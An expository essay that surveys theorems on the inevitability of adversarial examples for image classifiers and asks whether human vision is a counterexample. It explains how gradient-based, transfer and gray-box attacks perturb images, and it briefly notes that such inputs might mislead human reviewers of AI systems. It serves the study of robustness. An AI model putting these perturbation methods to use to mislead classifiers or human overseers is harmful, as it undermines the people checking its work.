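# Human perception as a counterexample to claims that adversarial examples are inevitable

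## The argument from human vision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. A classifier is any procedure that assigns an input one label from a fixed list; the best-studied ones are neural networks that label photographs. Since 2018, researchers have proved several theorems showing that no image classifier can avoid adversarial examples if certain conditions hold. A common reply is that people also classify images, and small changes to the pixels don't seem to fool them, so the conditions must be false of real photographs. The reply also matters in practice, because people rate, review and approve what AI systems do, and inputs that can mislead people looking at images might also mislead them in that work.

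*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) includes a photograph of bananas beside three copies altered by an algorithm, which could change each colour value by at most 1% of its full range. A human reader still sees bananas in all three copies, but ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, labels them a baseball, a power drill and an African crocodile.

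### Why the question came up in 2018

The algorithm behind the crocodile picture had access to the network's internals. For every colour value, it works out whether a slight increase or decrease would make "crocodile" more probable. It moves each value a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that has gone past the 1% limit, and repeats. Researchers call this a white-box attack, and it can't be used on a human. A black-box attack doesn't need access to the internals. In one kind, called transfer, the attacker builds a perturbation (the change added to the original image) against their own network, then tries it on the target. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, note that adversarial examples often carry over to networks with a different architecture or different training images, and may even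 carry over from a neural network to a decision tree. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, use an intermediate method, the gray-box attack, in which the target is a second network of the same design whose training started from a different random seed.

The first demonstrations of adversarial examples date from 2013, and the defences that followed didn't last. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) review these defences in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*. Early ones withstood the simple one-step attack then in use but failed against multi-step attacks. By 2018, other researchers had broken a batch of defences from a single machine-learning conference, including ones that compressed the image, added randomness or tried to detect tampering.

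The defence that held up best was adversarial training in a stronger, multi-step form. At each stage of training, an attack runs against the network as it currently stands and looks for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed limit. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that it gives the altered image its original label. It is slow: Gaziv and colleagues needed about eight days on four high-end graphics processors to train one such network. And in 2018 it was far from enough. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, put the best defended network below 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, when an attacker could change each colour value by only a few hundredths of its range. Ordinary networks scored above 95% on the same images with no attacker present. (The first of those figures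 is a robust accuracy, the share of test images a system still gets right under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the limit.)

Shafahi and colleagues cite this record as their reason for asking whether the defenders were attempting something impossible. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

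### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the reply to the theorems goes like this:

1. Every classifier that meets conditions A has adversarial examples. (These are the inevitability theorems.)
2. Human vision is a classifier of the same images.
3. Human vision has no adversarial examples.
4. So conditions A fail for real images.

Apart from one gap, the logic is fine provided that "adversarial example" means the same thing in premises 1 and 3. Conditions A are mostly about the images, in particular how widely images of one class spread through the space of all possible images. But some are about the classifier, which must, for instance, label every possible image, including static. Someone could therefore accept premises 1 and 3 but reject the conclusion by holding that the images meet the theorems' conditions and people break one of the conditions on classifiers.

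The argument appeared at about the same time as the theorems. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved one of the theorems for images that come from a smooth generative model, meaning a function that turns a list of random numbers into a picture that changes only gradually as the numbers change. The paper concludes that either small perturbations exist that fool people, or no smooth model with many random inputs can describe natural images. It leaves open which is true.

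Three months later, Bubeck and colleagues wrote that people "seem to be robust classifiers with low error rate", which suggests that real images change too abruptly for the Fawzi theorem to have much force. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejected in one clause the idea that robust classifiers might not exist, "since humans appear to robustly classify images". Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) developed the argument most fully in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They start from the conflict between the theorems and human vision, then prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class of images must lie almost entirely within a tiny part of image space.

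These are all theory papers, and they cite human robustness as an observation without testing it. Bubeck and colleagues and Pal and colleagues both add that this robustness is imperfect. Pal and colleagues also give defended networks as a second counterexample. Some of these networks come with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a given size will change the label they assign to a given image. The guarantees cover only some of the test images, but no one can offer a comparable proof for human vision.

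Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why every known algorithm is vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. If the argument from human vision succeeds, it counts against only the first. Nakkiran built on this work to argue that robust classifiers may have to be more complex than the ones people currently train.

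Elsayed and colleagues are the source of the best-known phrase in this debate. Before anyone had a working object-recognition program, they point out, researchers expected that one could be built, because brains recognise objects. In the same way, if the brain conclusively resisted some class of adversarial examples, that would be "an existence proof for a similar mechanism in machine learning security". They gave the opposite conditional equal space. If adversarial examples can fool the brain, security research should perhaps stop trying to build robust models and work on systems that stay secure with fragile models inside them. (Their own experiment, on people who saw each picture for a fraction of a second, pointed some way towards the second.)

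Premise 1 depends on what the theorems prove, under which conditions and for how large a change. Premise 2 depends on whether the theorems apply to people. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, say that they do. Their theorem is a problem for the argument because it puts no condition on what natural images are like. Step 4 then has no such condition to reject, so premise 3 must be rejected instead, at least for what Dai and Gifford count as a small perturbation.

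Premise 3 depends on what it would mean to fool a person and on what happens when experimenters try. Wichmann and Geirhos defend the premise as the "crocodile conjecture", which holds that no perturbation within the 1% limit will make a person see the bananas as a crocodile, though they say that, strictly speaking, nobody knows. Gaziv and colleagues describe human stability as the prevailing assumption and set out to overturn it. Salvatore and colleagues hedge their remark about human vision, saying that "at least" the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. This claim is much weaker than the premise, since a perturbation made for a network may be the wrong one for a brain.

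Measuring how real images are distributed also tests step 4 directly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found image classes packed more tightly than the theorems typically assume, which favours the argument. They also found that networks became easier to attack as image resolution increased, so the networks they tested weren't getting whatever protection the tight packing offers in principle.

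### Three readings of "inevitable"

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is "ill-posed". Part of the problem is that "inevitable" can be read in at least three ways.

The weakest version of the claim is that some input exists on which a small change flips the label, which is close to trivial. Dai and Gifford note that any class that doesn't fill all of image space contains images right next to its border. This applies to human vision too. If a picture morphs gradually from a cat into a dog, a viewer who must answer "cat" or "dog" has to switch somewhere, and the frame just before the switch is fragile. Shafahi and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the fragile image is one that can actually occur in the class, provided the class takes up enough volume. Defenders of human vision can still accept that people have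 borderline images.

A stronger reading is that most inputs have an adversarial example nearby. The main theorems make this claim, and human vision does look like a counterexample to it, because a tiny change to an ordinary photograph of a dog doesn't seem enough to make people see a cat. Premise 3 is therefore stated too strongly above. The argument requires only that most photographs have no adversarial example nearby for people, so a few trick images wouldn't undermine it, though a method that worked on nearly any photograph would.

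On the practical reading, "inevitable" means that an attacker can find the change. Proving that the change exists doesn't show this. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty among the ways a classifier might be safe in practice, and *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) examines whether limits on the attacker's computing power could protect a classifier that does have adversarial examples. According to *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), however, in some of the settings its theorems cover, attackers can find adversarial examples efficiently when the classifier is not perfectly accurate.

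The difference between an adversarial example existing and someone finding it matters a great deal for human vision. Wichmann and Geirhos explain that the usual search methods don't work on a human viewer because a person's answers are partly random, depend on what the person saw before, and provide no gradient (the information about which way to change each pixel). The theorems are about whether adversarial examples exist, whereas the observation behind premise 3, that nobody has been shown a banana and seen a crocodile, is evidence about whether attackers have found them.

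People's ability to cope with random noise also adds little to the argument. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that human object recognition is stable under quite large random perturbations, but Nakkiran points out that it is easy to train a network that withstands small random changes and still fails against adversarially chosen ones.

### Norms and budgets

The argument also leaves open how small a "small" change has to be. A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, so a 224 × 224 image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, while papers often rescale them to the range 0 to 1. A perturbation is another list of the same length, and a norm measures its size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square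 root of the sum of its squared entries. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size the attacker may use, and interpreting it requires knowing both the norm and the scale.

If every value moves by k steps on the 0–255 scale, the L2 length of the change on the 0–1 scale is (k/255) × √150,528, or about 1.52 × k. For comparison, Gaziv and colleagues give a maximum distance of about 388 between any two images of this size, and a typical distance of about 130 between images from ImageNet, the standard large photograph collection.

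| Change to every value (0–255 scale) | L∞ (0–1 scale) | L2 (0–1 scale) | Share of the typical distance between two photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.008 | about 3 | 2% |
| 8 | 0.031 | about 12 | 9% |
| 16 | 0.063 | about 24 | 19% |
| 32 | 0.125 | about 49 | 37% |

A half-and-half blend of two typical photographs is at a distance of about 65 from each of them. An attacker with a perturbation budget that large can therefore superimpose a second picture on the original, and it would be strange to call the result an adversarial example.

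The conversion gives the largest L2 length that an L∞ budget allows. An L2 budget of the same length is more permissive, because the attacker can distribute the change unevenly. An L2 budget of 30 allows a shift of about 20 steps in every value, or a change from black to white in 300 pixels with the other 49,876 left alone. L2 length also depends on image size. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, so changing each by 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 1.7, against 12 in the larger format.

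The argument works only if premises 1 and 3 use the same budget. The 1% limit in the crocodile conjecture is about 2.5 steps, or an L2 length of at most 3.9. Elsayed and colleagues used changes of 32 steps in their main conditions. If a theorem guarantees adversarial examples at an L2 length of 10, people whom nobody can fool at 3.9 are not a counterexample to it. The conjecture is also about a targeted attack, which aims for a label chosen in advance, whereas most of the theorems guarantee only that the label changes. Even if Wichmann and Geirhos are right that no one will ever see the crocodile, premise 3 would still be false if a change of the same size made people stop seeing bananas.

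## What the inevitability theorems prove

Nearly all of the inevitability theorems come from concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny. This is false in three dimensions, so mental pictures of balls and boxes are a poor guide to it.

### Concentration of measure

One percent of the Earth's radius is about 64 km. A strip running 64 km north from the equator covers 0.5% of the surface. Together with the southern hemisphere, it covers 50.5%, so nearly half the planet lies farther north.

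A sphere of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions has one dimension for each colour value in a 224 × 224 image. A point on it is a list of 150,528 numbers whose squares add up to 1. The squares average 1/150,528, so a typical number is around 1/388, or 0.0026, in size. A point's height above the equator is one of these numbers. For a random point, the height almost exactly follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0026. A strip 0.01 wide reaches nearly four standard deviations north of the equator, and only about one point in 19,000 lies beyond it. The southern hemisphere plus the strip now covers 99.995% of the sphere, whichever point is chosen as the pole.

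That result covers only half spheres, but a classifier can divide the space into regions of any shape. The isoperimetric inequality extends the result to other shapes. In its classical form, it states that of all closed surfaces enclosing a given volume, the sphere has the smallest area. A related version applies to sets of points on a sphere. The ε-expansion of a set is the set plus every point within a distance ε of it. If a set covers at least half of the sphere, its ε-expansion is at least as big as that of a half sphere. This is because a set grows outwards from its boundary, and a half sphere has the smallest boundary of any set its size. A ragged or chequered region has more boundary, so it expands faster. The half sphere is therefore the worst case for an attacker, and even then almost every point on the sphere is within a distance of 0.01 of it.

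### The sphere theorem

Shafahi and colleagues apply this to classifiers. They first suppose that images are points on the unit sphere in n dimensions, with distance measured along the surface. Each class c has a probability density on the sphere, and V_c is the highest value of that density divided by the density of an even spread. An evenly spread class has V_c = 1, and a class that evenly fills a tenth of the sphere has V_c = 10. The classifier can be any division of the sphere into labelled regions. The proof picks a class to which the classifier gives at most half of the sphere. (At most one class can have more than half, so nearly every class qualifies.) Then:

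1. The points with some label other than c cover at least half of the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the ε-expansion of that set covers at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. An image of class c is safe only if it lies outside the expansion. If it lies in the original set, the classifier already has it wrong, and if it lies in the added margin, a change of at most ε gives it a wrong label. The safe points therefore cover at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
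4. The class is nowhere more than V_c times as dense as an even spread, so a random image from it is safe with a probability of at most V_c · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For n = 150,528 and ε = 0.01, the exponent is −7.53, the exponential is 0.00054, and multiplying by √(π/8) = 0.627 gives 0.00034. If the class is evenly spread, at least 99.97% of its images are either already misclassified or within 0.01 of the boundary. Every image on the unit sphere has length 1, so 0.01 is 1% of an image's length. A uniform mid-grey picture of this size has an L2 length of 194 on the 0–1 scale, and 1% of that is equivalent to changing every value by about 1.3 steps out of 255.

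An evenly spread class covers the whole sphere, but the classifier assigns it at most half, so at least half of its images count toward the guarantee because they are "wrong already", without any attacker. A fairer case has two classes that each fill their own half of the sphere. Then V_c = 2, an accurate classifier is possible, and the guarantee only drops from 99.97% to 99.93%. But in this case, an image that an attacker pushes across the equator does belong to the other class. It still counts as an adversarial example under the theorem, because its new label differs from the class of the original image.

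The guarantee also weakens as a class becomes more tightly packed. It disappears once V_c reaches about 3,000 at ε = 0.01, or about 2 × 10¹³ at ε = 0.02.

### The cube theorem

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in an n-dimensional cube, not on a sphere. No single shape is known to grow slowest in the cube, because the answer depends on the set's volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues get around this by drawing n independent Gaussian random numbers and replacing each with the share of the bell curve below it, so 0 becomes 0.5. This gives a uniformly random point in the cube. The bell curve is never taller than 1/√(2π), so the replacement shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. For Gaussian points, the slowest-growing sets are half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. So a set that fills at least half of the cube will, after an L2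 expansion of ε, fill at least Φ(√(2π) · ε) of it, where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z.

The remaining steps are the same as on the sphere. In the paper's printed form, a random image from class c is either wrong already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U_c · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here ε is the perturbation budget, and U_c is the density bound, the highest value of the class's probability density in the cube. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U_c = 1, the lowest possible value, and a class spread evenly over a fraction v of the cube has U_c = 1/v. As before, the classifier must assign the class at most half of the space.

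A simple example shows how close the boundary is. The images are static, with every colour value random between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels an image "dark" if its average value is below 0.5 and "bright" otherwise. The typical L2 distance from an image to the boundary is 0.29, however many pixels there are. Reaching the boundary from a typical 224 × 224 image takes a change of only a fifth of one step on the 0–255 scale to each value.

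The same example shows that the exponent in the printed formula is wrong. At ε = 1.5, about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ of all static is on the dark side and out of the attacker's reach, which is more than the 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ that the formula allows. The paper's lemma leaves 1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the cube safe, and the standard estimate for the tail of a bell curve turns this into exp(−πε²)/(2πε), without the extra 2 in the exponent. A summary of the paper on a University of Maryland website also gives πε². The correction raises the budget needed for a given guarantee by a factor of about 1.4 but doesn't affect the rest of the argument. The figures below use πε².

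For an evenly spread class, at least 99.3% of images are guaranteed to be misclassified or to become so after a perturbation of size 1 or less. Shafahi and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 10 to illustrate attacks on ResNet-50. With that budget, the guarantee holds even if U_c, the upper bound on the class's density, is as large as 10¹³⁸.

That allowance is smaller than it sounds. Suppose a class consists of static whose values stay between 0 and 0.9. It fills 0.9^150,528 of the cube, so U_c is about 10⁶⁸⁸⁸, and the theorem guarantees nothing until the budget reaches about 71, more than half the typical distance between two photographs. The missing guarantee partly reflects real robustness, not just a loose proof. The average value of such an image is about 0.45, so to make the brightness classifier label it "bright", an attacker must raise every value by 0.05, which is an L2 change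 of 19. With a budget of 10, practically no image is safe when values are spread evenly over the full range, but cutting a tenth off that range makes practically every image safe.

Shafahi and colleagues' weaker theorem, that at least one image in the class has an adversarial example, requires the class to fill at least ½ · exp(−πε²) of the cube. At a budget of 10, a class is large enough if it contains a smaller cube with sides of 0.998. Sides of 0.043 would be enough at a budget of 388, but 388 is the full diameter of the original cube, and Shafahi and colleagues warn that a valid bound needn't involve a small perturbation.

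### Why the theorem is weak for L∞

The cube theorem gives the same formula for L∞ as for L2, which makes it almost useless for L∞. An L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the whole picture, so only budgets far below 1 are interesting. For a change of 8 steps out of 255, or ε = 0.031, the formula gives a negative probability even when U_c = 1. The sharper expression with Φ gives 53.1%, but half of an evenly spread class is misclassified before any attack, so the attacker has gained only about 3 percentage points.

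A better proof wouldn't strengthen the L∞ result much. Suppose a classifier reads one colour value, ignores all the others, and answers according to whether that value is above or below 0.5. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.031 can change its answer only when the value is within 0.031 of the threshold. That adds 3.1% of all static to the region the classifier gets wrong, which is exactly the gain in the theorem. An L2 attacker can use the whole budget on that one value, so a budget of 0.5 always suffices. Shafahi and colleagues say that sets of this sort exist and that their L∞ result is therefore quite tight.

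The theorems do give some guarantee for problems with many classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so any classifier must assign at least one class no more than a thousandth of the cube. If the images of that class fill such a region evenly, the sharper formula guarantees that at least 23% of them are misclassified or within 8 steps of another label.

A separate theorem covers attacks that change only a few values (the L0 norm). The probability is then at least 1 − 2U_c · exp(−ε²/n), where ε is the number of changed values. In an evenly spread class of 224 × 224 images, changing 893 values, or 0.6% of the total, is enough for 99% of images, though each value may change by any amount.

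### Ways out of the theorems

Shafahi and colleagues discuss how real classifiers might escape the theorems' bounds, most importantly if the data are so concentrated that U_c grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. U_c would even be infinite if the photographs of a class lay on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, because such a surface has no volume.

They reply that an attacker can first add a little random noise to each value, which thickens the sheet and gives it some volume, and then look for an adversarial example of the thickened class. They say this keeps the argument relevant "at least in theory", and the qualification is needed. In the extreme case of a class with a single photograph and noise of up to 8 steps in either direction, U_c is finite but about 10 to the power of 181,000, and the theorem needs a budget of 364 in a cube whose diameter is 388. A real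 class contains far more than one picture, so its U_c would be lower, but the noise alone doesn't reduce it to a useful value. How tightly real photographs are packed has to be measured.

A classifier could also abstain on some inputs. The regions it labels may then occupy only a tiny part of the cube, and the proof no longer applies. An attacker can still do damage by pushing good images into the region where the classifier abstains, but abstaining is usually less harmful than giving a confident wrong label.

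Another possibility is to compress the image before classifying it, for instance with JPEG, so that the attacker has fewer dimensions to work with. This helps only if the compression keeps what the classifier needs and doesn't pack the classes much more loosely. The last possibility they list is that adversarial examples may be computationally hard to find.

### Whether more pixels make images easier to attack

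These results imply that high-resolution images are more vulnerable only if V_c or U_c stays the same as n grows, and Shafahi and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that it needn't. People often conclude without this condition that higher resolution must make images more vulnerable, and the formulas seem to support them because the safe share on the sphere shrinks exponentially with n.

"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" starts with MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and enlarges each image by turning every pixel into a b × b block of identical pixels. The enlarged images have b² times as many dimensions but no new information. Enlarging a perturbation of L2 length ε increases its length to bε, because each squared change appears b² times. The paper proves that if every classifier of the original images has adversarial examples within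 ε for a certain share of images, then every classifier of the enlarged images has them within bε for at least the same share, and the converse also holds.

The proof converts classifiers between the two sizes. Any classifier of large pictures can be used on small ones by enlarging them first, and this fails only when the large-picture classifier fails. Conversely, any classifier of small pictures can be used on large ones by averaging each block, which turns a perturbation of length bε into one of at most ε. Enlarging a picture also makes it b times as long, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. U_c rises at exactly the rate needed to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

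Trained networks don't automatically become more robust at higher resolution. With ordinary training, networks for enlarged MNIST were far easier to attack than networks for the original. With adversarial training, they behaved as the theorem predicts, and the perturbation size at which accuracy collapsed doubled from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and again at 112 × 112. The paper attributes the extra fragility of the ordinary networks to training, since the best possible classifier is no more vulnerable at higher resolution.

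"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" then compares 56 × 56 MNIST with CIFAR-10. The two have almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but CIFAR-10 was much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Neighbouring pixels in the enlarged digits are nearly always identical, so the digits are tightly packed, while the CIFAR-10 photographs vary more and are more spread out. The paper concludes that the complexity of the images matters more than their number of pixels. The comparison is some evidence for this, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the data, because CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn. The paper claims only that the data explain the gap "at least in part".

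This is why they call the question of inevitability "ill-posed". Every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, but that limit depends on the data, the norm and what the attacker may do. Nobody can calculate it for real images, because the exact distribution of those images is unknown. They nevertheless suspect that the limits for complex image classes "may be far worse than our intuition tells us".

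### How the other theorems differ

The other main results use the same geometry with different assumptions and different definitions of an adversarial example. Some definitions require only that the label change, while others require the new label to be wrong for the changed image. Under the stricter definition, a classifier that never errs has no adversarial examples.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) take the second view in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. Their data lie evenly on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no mistakes on 20 million test points. An attack that stayed on the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on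 the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains how errors can be both rare and close. If a classifier correctly classifies a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ above. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits this average distance to about 0.10. Raising that limit fourfold would require an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one of the networks, whose design suited the task, learned a perfect boundary when it had enough training data.

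*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) also requires true errors, but it replaces the spheres with any space in which measure concentrates. The proof expands the set of errors twice. Suppose that the classifier is wrong on 1% of the space, and that expanding any half of the space by a distance b₁ leaves out less than 1%. Then more than half of all images must lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the images farther away would make up at least half of the space, and expanding that half by b₁ would include some of the errors, which is a contradiction. A second expansion, starting from the images within b₁ of an error, takes in nearly all the rest.

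The same proof covers spheres, cubes, Gaussian data and any data whose values are independent. In that last case, an attacker needs to change on the order of √n of the n values, and √n is 388 for the standard image size. Mahloujifar and colleagues suspect that most "natural" spaces concentrate in this way but leave open whether the space of images does.

The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues requires only that a perturbation change the label. It assumes that images come from a smooth generative model that takes d independent Gaussian numbers as input, and that moving the input by one unit moves the image by at most L. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images within η of a different label is at least 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²), which is 83% for η = 2L. If L is 1 and the images are scaled so that their average length is close to √d, a perturbation of length 2 is about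 20% of the average image's length when d = 100, and 2% when d = 10,000.

This theorem applies even to a flawless classifier, because the generative model can produce the changed image, which may really belong to the other class. Fawzi and colleagues could therefore apply it directly to people. They also prove that if two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of images, and no label is too common, then for at least the share above minus 2δ of images, some perturbation of the image changes both classifiers' labels. If one classifier is a person and the other is a network that agrees with that person on 95% of images, then at least 73% of images have a shared perturbation of length 2L or less. If images are generated smoothly, as the model assumes, this proves that the perturbations exist for the person without a search.

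*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) proves the broadest of these results, a "no free lunch" theorem for any class that satisfies an inequality due to Michel Talagrand. The inequality requires that, for every other distribution ν over the same space, the Wasserstein distance W₂ between the class and ν is at most σ · √(2 · KL). W₂ measures how far probability must be moved to turn the class into ν, and KL, the relative entropy, measures how easily ν can be statistically distinguished from the class. The constant σ acts as the class's natural noise level. If a classifier has an error rate e on the class, its robust accuracy falls steeply once the allowed perturbation exceeds σ · √(2 ln(1/e)), which is 3.0σ for an error rate of 1% and 5.3σ for one in a million.

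Several of the earlier settings then differ only in the value of σ, which is 1/√(n − 1) on a unit sphere, about 0.40 for L2 in an evenly filled cube, and L for a smooth generator. The condition doesn't require the class to fill much of the space, so it also covers the static with values between 0 and 0.9, for which σ is about 0.36. Any classifier that gets 1% of that static wrong becomes vulnerable at a budget of about 1.1. The brightness classifier stays safe at a budget of 10 only because its error rate on the static is below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, far lower than the rate at which people mislabel ordinary photographs.

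Dohmatob also states an L∞ version in which the critical budget is smaller by a factor of √n. This version can't hold for every classifier. Suppose each example in a class consists of 10,000 independent Gaussian values with σ = 1, and a classifier uses only one of them and gets 1% of the class wrong. At an L∞ budget of 0.06, the stated bound limits robust accuracy to about 1%, but an attacker can lower accuracy only from 99% to 98.8%. The conversion between norms behind this version works for L1 and L2 but fails for L∞, for the same reason that the cube theorem is weak for L∞.

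| Theorem | Condition on the data | Condition on the classifier | Must it make errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shafahi and colleagues | No class packed too tightly (V_c or U_c not too large) | Labels every point, and gives the class at most half of the space | No |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points spread evenly over two concentric spheres | None | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any space in which measure concentrates | None | Yes |
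| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function turns Gaussian numbers into images | No label covers more than half of the images | No |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality | None | Yes |

None of these theorems involves neurons, layers or training. Anyone who argues that their conditions don't hold for human vision will mostly have to reject something in the second column.

### A theorem about networks

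*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) places its main conditions on the network rather than on the distribution of images. It studies convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, with weights drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. For any fixed image whose values are at most 1 in size, there is at least a 95% probability that a single step along the gradient reverses the network's yes-or-no answer. If the image has n values, most of them not close to zero, the step's L2 length is on the order of the image's L2 length divided by √n, which is essentially the smallest possible.

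The argument shows that for most random weights, the network's output at the image is at most some constant a, the slope of the output is at least C, and the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving that distance downhill therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to take it past zero. The argument doesn't use concentration in the space of images. It requires a fixed number of layers, limits on how much the width can grow from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function (the function each unit applies to its input). The widely used ReLU isn't smooth, so the proof doesn't cover it.

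These are all conditions on the network. The theorem's only condition on the data is a limit on the size of each value, which every digital image meets. "Most" in the title refers to random choices of weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover trained networks, and it covers human vision only if the visual system is a random convolutional network of this kind. A perfectly robust classifier for the same images could exist even if the theorem is true, so human robustness, if it is real, would not be evidence against the theorem.

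## Whether natural images meet the theorems' assumptions

The cube theorem gives no guarantee for a class that is packed too tightly, and its limit is very strict. Suppose a class of 224 × 224 images evenly fills a smaller cube with sides of length s. Its density bound U_c is then (1/s)^150,528, and the guarantee rises above zero only if

150,528 × ln(1/s) < πε² + ln(2πε).

For an L2 budget of 10, the right-hand side is 318, so s must be greater than 0.998. For a budget of 30, it is 2,833, so s must be greater than 0.981. (The exponent that Shafahi and colleagues printed would give 0.996 and 0.963, which makes no practical difference.) A class that spreads evenly over all but the brightest of the 256 levels of each value has sides of 255/256, or 0.996, which is too small for any guarantee at a budget of 10. Leaving out the five brightest levels also removes the guarantee at a budget of 30.

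Photographs use all 256 levels, but the values depend on each other. A pixel in a patch of sky is nearly the same colour as the pixel beside it. Suppose knowing one value narrowed the next to a fifth of the full range, which is a mild restriction for a photograph. The class would then fill only about 0.2^150,528 of the cube, and the theorem would guarantee nothing for budgets below 278, which is more than twice the typical distance between two photographs.

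### How densely photographs are packed

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimated the probability density of natural images. They trained a network on photographs with varying amounts of added noise. One part of the training teaches the network how the log probability of an image changes when the image changes, which amounts to learning to remove the noise. The other part teaches it how the log probability changes with the noise level. This makes the probabilities of very different photographs comparable, because under heavy noise the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian and its density is easy to calculate. As a check, they trained two networks on separate sets of photographs, which assigned nearly identical probabilities to the same images.

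On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the network needed an average of 3.36 bits per colour value to describe an image. Seven earlier models needed between 2.99 and 3.81. Static that uses all 256 levels evenly needs 8 bits, 4.64 more than the network needed for the photographs. The photographs are therefore as tightly packed as if they filled a cube with sides of 0.04. These images have 12,288 values, so U_c is at least about 10^17,000. With a U_c that large, the cube theorem gives no guarantee for budgets below 112, but no two images of this size can be more than 111 apart.

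Such figures can shift by half a bit or more depending on how researchers shrink the photographs or convert between whole-number and continuous values, but the gap is over 4 bits. The figures also describe the whole collection, whereas the theorem is about single classes. This difference only strengthens the result, because a class is on average no more spread out than the collection it belongs to.

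So photographs clearly fail the cube theorem's condition, but that doesn't rule out the other theorems. Pal and colleagues point out that "concentration" has two meanings in this literature. They use it to mean that a class lies mostly inside a tiny volume, which helps the defender. Concentration of measure means that sets expand quickly, which helps the attacker. A class can have both properties, as static with values between 0 and 0.9 does. Dohmatob's theorem and the one in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* rely on the second property, so they can still apply to a class that lies mostly inside a tiny volume. Testing whether photographs meet their condition requires measuring how fast sets of real photographs expand.

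### Measuring concentration on real datasets

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a way to do this in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They fix an error rate, say 5%, and look for a region of image space that contains at least 5% of the photographs and whose ε-expansion contains as few other photographs as possible. If a classifier made all its mistakes inside that region, the expansion would contain exactly the photographs that an attacker could turn into mistakes. The best region therefore gives the lowest attack success rate possible for any classifier with that error rate.

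Because nobody can search every possible region, and a dataset is only a sample, the researchers searched simple families of shapes. For L∞, they used everything outside a set of boxes, and for L2, a set of balls. They proved that the result approaches the true value as the number of shapes and the number of images grow together at suitable rates. For L∞, their algorithm ranks the training images by how close their neighbours are, groups those with the closest neighbours into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. It then counts how many test images fall in that region before and after expansion.

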